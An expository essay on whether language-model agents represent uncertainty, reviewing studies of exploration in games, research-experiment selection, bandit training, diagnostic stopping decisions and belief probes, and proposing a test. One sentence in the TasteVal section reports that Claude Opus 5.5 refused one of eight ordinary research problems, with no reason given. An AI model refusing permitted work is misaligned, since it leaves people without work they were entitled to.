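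The games are better suited to testing transfer. *VISTA* (2026), which evaluates Claude Opus 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, notes that the levels of a game share mechanics but introduce new objects, layouts or constraints. An agent that tracks which rules it has established should probe the new objects in a later level but not the familiar ones, whereas an agent that routinely tries every control would start again at each level. Counting probes of old and new objects separately would distinguish the two agents, which the overall score can't do.

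Early results on these games were poor. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the top AI system in an early competition had an action efficiency of 12.58%, but that system was not a language model. Language models may struggle partly because they have trouble reading the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the games in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The researchers call the comparison crude, and text may have made the games harder for people. Even so, a low score on the visual games is weak evidence that a model can't explore.

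### Choosing research experiments

The strongest recent success comes from AI research, where each experiment uses time on an expensive processor. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems, such as how to fine-tune a model or select training text. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. This separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one processor.

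Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each problem became the baseline. The compute multiplier compares how much computing the baseline and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It attempted seven of the eight problems and refused the other.

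Choosing experiments this well does not necessarily involve tracking which hypotheses are still open. One simple alternative, which does poorly here, is to change one thing at a time and keep each change that raises the score, remembering only the best result so far, much as a greedy agent does in a bandit task. Older models such as o1 mostly adjusted the settings of their first working solution, and o1 had a multiplier of 0.07.

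Broad knowledge of published methods is a more serious rival explanation, since a model that starts with a good idea needs fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a newly invented component. Most submissions from the more efficient runs combined existing methods, as did most of the experts' submissions. The problems were new and unpublished, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. Their success is good evidence of transfer to new problems, but they could have been transferring knowledge of which methods usually work.

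There is some evidence that the models look for the particular information they lack. When the researchers withheld the scoring method for four problems, the models built their own test sets in almost every run. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts in the baseline had known the scoring method.

The models were less careful about whether a result was real. Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be chance. The strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than the variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different starting values. A researcher who recognized that a small gain might be chance would have had a reason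 to repeat the experiment, although each repeat used computing time.

The study can't test when models would stop gathering evidence, because the rules required them to use the whole budget. Models could cancel an experiment that was going badly, but Claude Fable 5.1 usually did so only when the code had a fault. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working while it waited for results, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and stated what would lead it to abandon an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient this way, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

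Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between predicting that the last score would repeat and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. A model that can predict an experiment's result can skip that experiment and use the computing time for one whose result is less certain. To do so, it must also identify which of its predictions are unreliable. An experimenter could test this by asking a model for a range of likely scores for each of several possible experiments, then checking whether it runs those with wide ranges when the results could change what it does next.

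## Whether a learned routine can represent uncertainty

A model that chooses experiments well has been trained on many papers by researchers who chose theirs well, and its developers may have rewarded it when its research succeeded. Models that search the web or question users have also learned from people who do so, and many have been rewarded for it. Learning could explain how the models acquired all of this behaviour, but that doesn't rule out represented uncertainty, since a search could be learned and also come from represented uncertainty.

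A learned routine, as defined here, runs whether or not the agent lacks the information, so it doesn't represent uncertainty. It is still an open question whether training produces only such routines or also procedures that work by tracking what the agent doesn't know.

### The argument from copying

A model trained to predict text about people who seek information when they are unsure has to reproduce the information-seeking, but the training doesn't check whether a state of uncertainty causes it. Training with rewards has the same limitation. If the word "recent" is almost as good a predictor of when a search will help as missing knowledge is, a model that responds to the word will get almost as much reward.

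This argument weakens the evidence from behaviour. Suppose an agent that represents uncertainty has a 0.9 probability of searching selectively, and an observer is initially 50% sure that an agent represents uncertainty. An animal without relevant training might have only a 0.1 probability of searching selectively if it doesn't represent uncertainty, so seeing such an animal search selectively should make the observer 90% sure that it does. If a model that doesn't represent uncertainty has a 0.6 probability of copying selective searching, the same observation should make the observer only 60% sure.

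Copying could also lead a model to search based on what someone else doesn't know. To predict when a character in a story will search a room for a letter, a model has to track what the character doesn't know, even if the story has already revealed where the letter is. A model that learned to search from such text might look up whatever a typical person would need to look up, including facts it could recall by itself. One way to check for this is to control for how many people would know the answer, as Ackerman did.

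### Where a capacity came from and how it works

Knowing where a capacity came from isn't enough to know how it works. A medical student who learned from textbooks and exams to order a blood test when two diagnoses remain plausible may still decide when to order one by considering which diagnoses are plausible.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a similar reply to sceptics such as Murray Shanahan, who argued that a language model by itself has no real knowledge, since "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They object that this argument infers how a system achieves its goal from the goal itself. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, but humans still came to track the truth about many things. A model trained to predict text might likewise track how open a question is because this improves its predictions.

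The reply establishes only a possibility, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may turn out to have no beliefs. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces procedures that track what is unknown.

### Exploring without training to explore

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on bandit tasks instead of ordinary text. The network received a record of up to 500 choices among five options, with their payoffs, and had to predict which option was best. The researchers supplied the right answer and never rewarded the network for exploring.

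The network then played new bandits, starting with an empty record. At each step, a program drew an option at random according to the network's probabilities and added the result to the record. Over 500 steps, the network's regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

The two buttons from the earlier bandit example show why. A had paid on 11 of 20 presses and B on 1 of 2, and Thompson sampling pressed B about 43% of the time. If every payoff probability is equally common in the training tasks, B is the better button in about 43% of the tasks with this record, so training loss is lowest when the network gives B a probability of about 0.43. An agent that samples its presses from the network's probabilities then presses B as often as Thompson sampling does.

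Lee and colleagues proved that such a network makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as a general form of Thompson sampling. The proof assumes that the network has learned its training data perfectly and that the choices in the training records depended only on what the chooser had seen. People often break the second condition because they know more than a record of their choices shows. When the researchers added choices by an expert who already knew the best option, the network learned a different strategy. Given a fixed record, it behaved like a rule that lowers the scores of rarely tried options, whereas UCB raises them. The strategy a network learns by copying therefore depends on what the people or programs it copies already knew.

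The original network's probabilities are about the world, since each is the probability that a given option is best. They are spread out when the record is short, change with the evidence and guide the choice, so they meet the definition of represented uncertainty. The network also explored well when payoffs were noisier or less noisy than in training. However, the researchers' program made the random draw that turned the network's uncertainty into exploration.

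### Copying an exploration rule

In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on UCB's choices in recorded games. They compared many combinations of model and method on 16 bandit tasks and scored each by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which it earned significantly more than its rival. Training raised Flash's win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%. The best result from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro was 60.0%, and UCB itself reached 90.6%. Flash's prompt listed only past choices and payoffs, not how little Flash knew about each option.

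The training also transferred to harder games. After training on easy games with five options, Flash had a win rate of 48.4% in hard games with twenty options, compared with 34.0% without training. The comparison is not exact, because the untrained model received a summary of past results, while the trained model received a full list.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the strategies that such training produces, because a higher win rate doesn't show that a model explores. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for matching UCB's choices without showing it UCB's formula. After training on games of 50 presses, the model did at least as well as UCB in games of 300 presses and in games with unfamiliar kinds of payoff.

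The version of UCB that the model learned from adds a bonus of 0.5√(ln *t* / *n*) to a button's average, where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* the number for that button. In 98% of its written reasoning, the model instead used a bonus of 0.5√(ln(*n* + 1) / *n*). For a button pressed twice, UCB's bonus grows from 0.62 after 22 total presses to 0.84 after 300, while the model's stays at 0.37. UCB therefore eventually returns to a neglected button, but the model may never. In 6 of 64 games, the trained model never chose the best button in the second half, compared with 3 games for UCB and none for the model before training. These numbers are too small to establish that the trained model did worse than UCB.

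The model's formula still reflects uncertainty, because it gives a larger bonus to buttons the model has tried less often. Training seems to have produced a procedure that tracks uncertainty but explores too little in long games. The formula doesn't fully explain the model's choices, though. The model often made arithmetic mistakes, and when it departed from the formula, it chose the button with the best average more than 86% of the time.

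Chen and colleagues trained another version on worked examples of the UCB calculation, using games in which every payoff was 0 or 1. In games where payoffs could be negative, it made systematic errors and often did not use its own results. So a model can learn the steps of a calculation about uncertainty but be unable to apply them reliably to unfamiliar numbers.

### Learning when enough is known

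*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions. A separate model then made the diagnosis. After ordinary training on examples of when to stop and when to continue, the model became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. This learned routine was fairly useful because longer conversations usually contain more information.

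To remove this cue, the researchers built pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one, the patient's last answer raised the diagnosing model's success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and the correct decision was to stop. The other differed only in the last question and answer, which left the success rate below 30%, and the correct decision was to continue. Both had the same number of questions, so a model could not tell them apart by counting.

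After training on these pairs, the model's probability of stopping rose sharply when the decisive information arrived in the three conversations the researchers plotted. On 102 conversations that included new pairs, it made the right decision 85% of the time, up from 57% before training. A version that also learned to explain its decisions transferred to skin diseases, where it did better than stopping after a fixed number of questions. The untrained model and the one with ordinary training did worse than stopping after a fixed number.

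In both methods the model learned from examples, but only ordinary training produced a routine that ignored what the patient had said. The model may still have learned from the pairs that certain kinds of answer, such as a positive test result, usually settle a diagnosis. A stricter test would use an answer that settles the diagnosis in one case but not in another.

### Right answers and good guesses

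*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the training signal matters in a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then learned which flight the user preferred. It had to infer what the user cared about, such as price or number of stops.

The researchers trained one version of each model on the right answers and another on the guesses of a program that applied Bayes' rule. Training on the guesses worked better, even though the program's early guesses were often wrong. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B recommended the right flight 37% of the time before training, 61% after training on right answers, and 76% after training on guesses. The program scored 81%. The benefits of training on guesses carried over to hotels and online shopping. One likely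 reason guesses worked better is that the right answer in the first round depends on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred, whereas the program's guess depends only on the evidence.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used probes to read beliefs about the user's preferences from the activations of both versions of Gemma. The probes were more accurate on the version trained on guesses. The researchers then mixed in activations linked to a particular preference, such as for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief required it and stayed the same otherwise. The version trained on guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, and the version trained on right answers 52%, which is close to chance.

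The version trained on right answers seems to have held beliefs that it didn't fully use. Recommendations calculated from the beliefs the probes read matched the Bayesian program's 9 percentage points more often than the version's own recommendations did. For the version trained on guesses, the gain was only 2 points. Both versions learned the same task by the same procedure, so we can't tell whether a model acts on its beliefs just from knowing that it learned its behaviour.

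Unlike the experiments that steered a model's confidence, this one changed a model's belief about a particular fact outside the model. But getting an effect required altering eight layers and 33 positions in the text. The experiment also changed which preference the model attributed to the user rather than how uncertain it was, and the model had no way to seek more information.

### How far training carries over

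If a model has learned only to respond to certain cues, its searching should get worse when the cues change. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of post-training for information-seeking, reports that trained models have coped with search limits they had not met in training and with unfamiliar questions that require tools. Some models trained on a closed collection of documents also improved on the open web.

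Ways of wording a query transfer less well between search engines. This is weak evidence against represented uncertainty, because an agent can represent exactly what information it lacks without having learned how a new search engine responds to its wording.

Two gaps in the evidence matter more. In their survey, Huang and colleagues find that studies have improved decisions about when to search but have not shown that models can accurately predict how much a search will help. Studies of repeated searching have measured accuracy and efficiency, which don't show whether a model's next step suits what it has just found. To test this, they propose changing only the latest search result, keeping the question, earlier steps and remaining budget the same, and checking whether the model responds appropriately.

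### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state works like a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree, and they need some adapting to apply to uncertainty:

- *Accuracy*: beliefs read from the model should mostly be true on subjects it should know about. A state of uncertainty should be stronger where the model's answers are more often wrong. It should also be strong for claims that nobody could settle, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.
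- *Coherence*: beliefs should fit together and survive rewording. A model that is sure Paris is in France should be sure that "Paris is not in France" is false. If it is unsure of a claim, it should be equally unsure of the claim's negation.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state should work across subjects.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state in producing its output, so altering the state should change the output in a fitting way.

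No single standard is enough to show that a routine represents uncertainty. Some probes for truth were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to 40–60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. On *JevBench* (2026), a model that gives every possible answer the same probability, regardless of the question, scores 89.4 out of 100 for coherence. That model would always appear uncertain, whatever evidence it received.

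Requiring perfect coherence would also be too strict. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' probabilities are rarely exactly coherent but generally need only modest adjustments to become so. Uniformity seems the least important of the four here, because it mainly makes the state useful to researchers. A model could encode doubts about places differently from doubts about numbers and still act sensibly on both.

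The standards were designed for beliefs and don't suit every internal state. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to emotion-like states in models and finds no direct counterpart to accuracy, since an emotion is neither true nor false. The standards suit uncertainty better because researchers can compare it with how often the model is wrong.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because the models of 2024 could do little except produce text. Agents now give researchers much more behaviour to study. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' choices fitted their measured beliefs in medical screening, the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. It concludes that the idea of belief helps predict what highly capable models do. This supports attributing beliefs to them, but the flight experiment shows why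 testing for use also requires changing the internal state.

### Two agents and a test

Rewards could train one agent to search whenever a question contains a date, and another to search when its probabilities for the possible answers are nearly equal.

The date agent's internal signal could look quite accurate on Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions, where treating a time cue as a sign of missing knowledge would be right about 79% of the time. It would be much less accurate on a set that included dated questions the agent could answer and undated ones it couldn't. The signal also isn't coherent, since replacing "on 3 June" with "at the last meeting" would switch it off without making the answer any clearer. It isn't uniform across subjects either, because it can't detect uncertainty about which sales report a user wants.

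But the date agent does use its signal, and would stop searching if researchers removed that signal. So a steering experiment that only switched searching on and off would not distinguish the two agents.

The flat agent's probabilities could meet all four standards, provided they are probabilities of different answers and not just of different wordings. The agent would still judge the value of information poorly, because it would search even when searching took too many resources or the answer could not affect its choice.

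An experiment with invented facts could distinguish the agents. Suppose an agent reads that Alvarez, Brandt, Costa or Dunn chaired a meeting in person, each with equal probability. The agent earns 1 point for naming the chair and loses 0.1 points if it opens the minutes first. It also reads a note listing three people who were abroad that day. In one version, the note lists Brandt, Costa and Dunn, so the chair must be Alvarez. In the other, it lists Evans, Fox and Gray, so all four candidates remain equally likely.

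| | Date agent | Flat agent |
|---|---|---|
| Date given, three candidates abroad | Opens the minutes | Answers "Alvarez" |
| Date given, three other people abroad | Opens the minutes | Opens the minutes |
| No date, three candidates abroad | Answers | Answers "Alvarez" |
| No date, three other people abroad | Guesses | Opens the minutes |

The two notes have the same form and length, so an agent has to compare the names with the list of candidates to respond correctly. Notes that rule out only one or two candidates would test whether the agent represents degrees of uncertainty. The minutes are worth up to 0.75 points with four candidates left, 0.67 with three and 0.5 with two. If the researchers raised the deduction for opening the minutes to 0.6 points, an agent that weighed its uncertainty against the deduction should open them with three or four candidates left, but guess with two.

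An agent could pass by counting the remaining names, so the researchers should also alter its activations. With the note that leaves the question open, they could raise the agent's represented probability for Alvarez in one run and for Brandt in another, keeping the changes within the normal range. The flat agent should then stop opening the minutes in both runs and answer "Alvarez" in the first and "Brandt" in the second. A change that only discouraged searching would not produce the matching answers.
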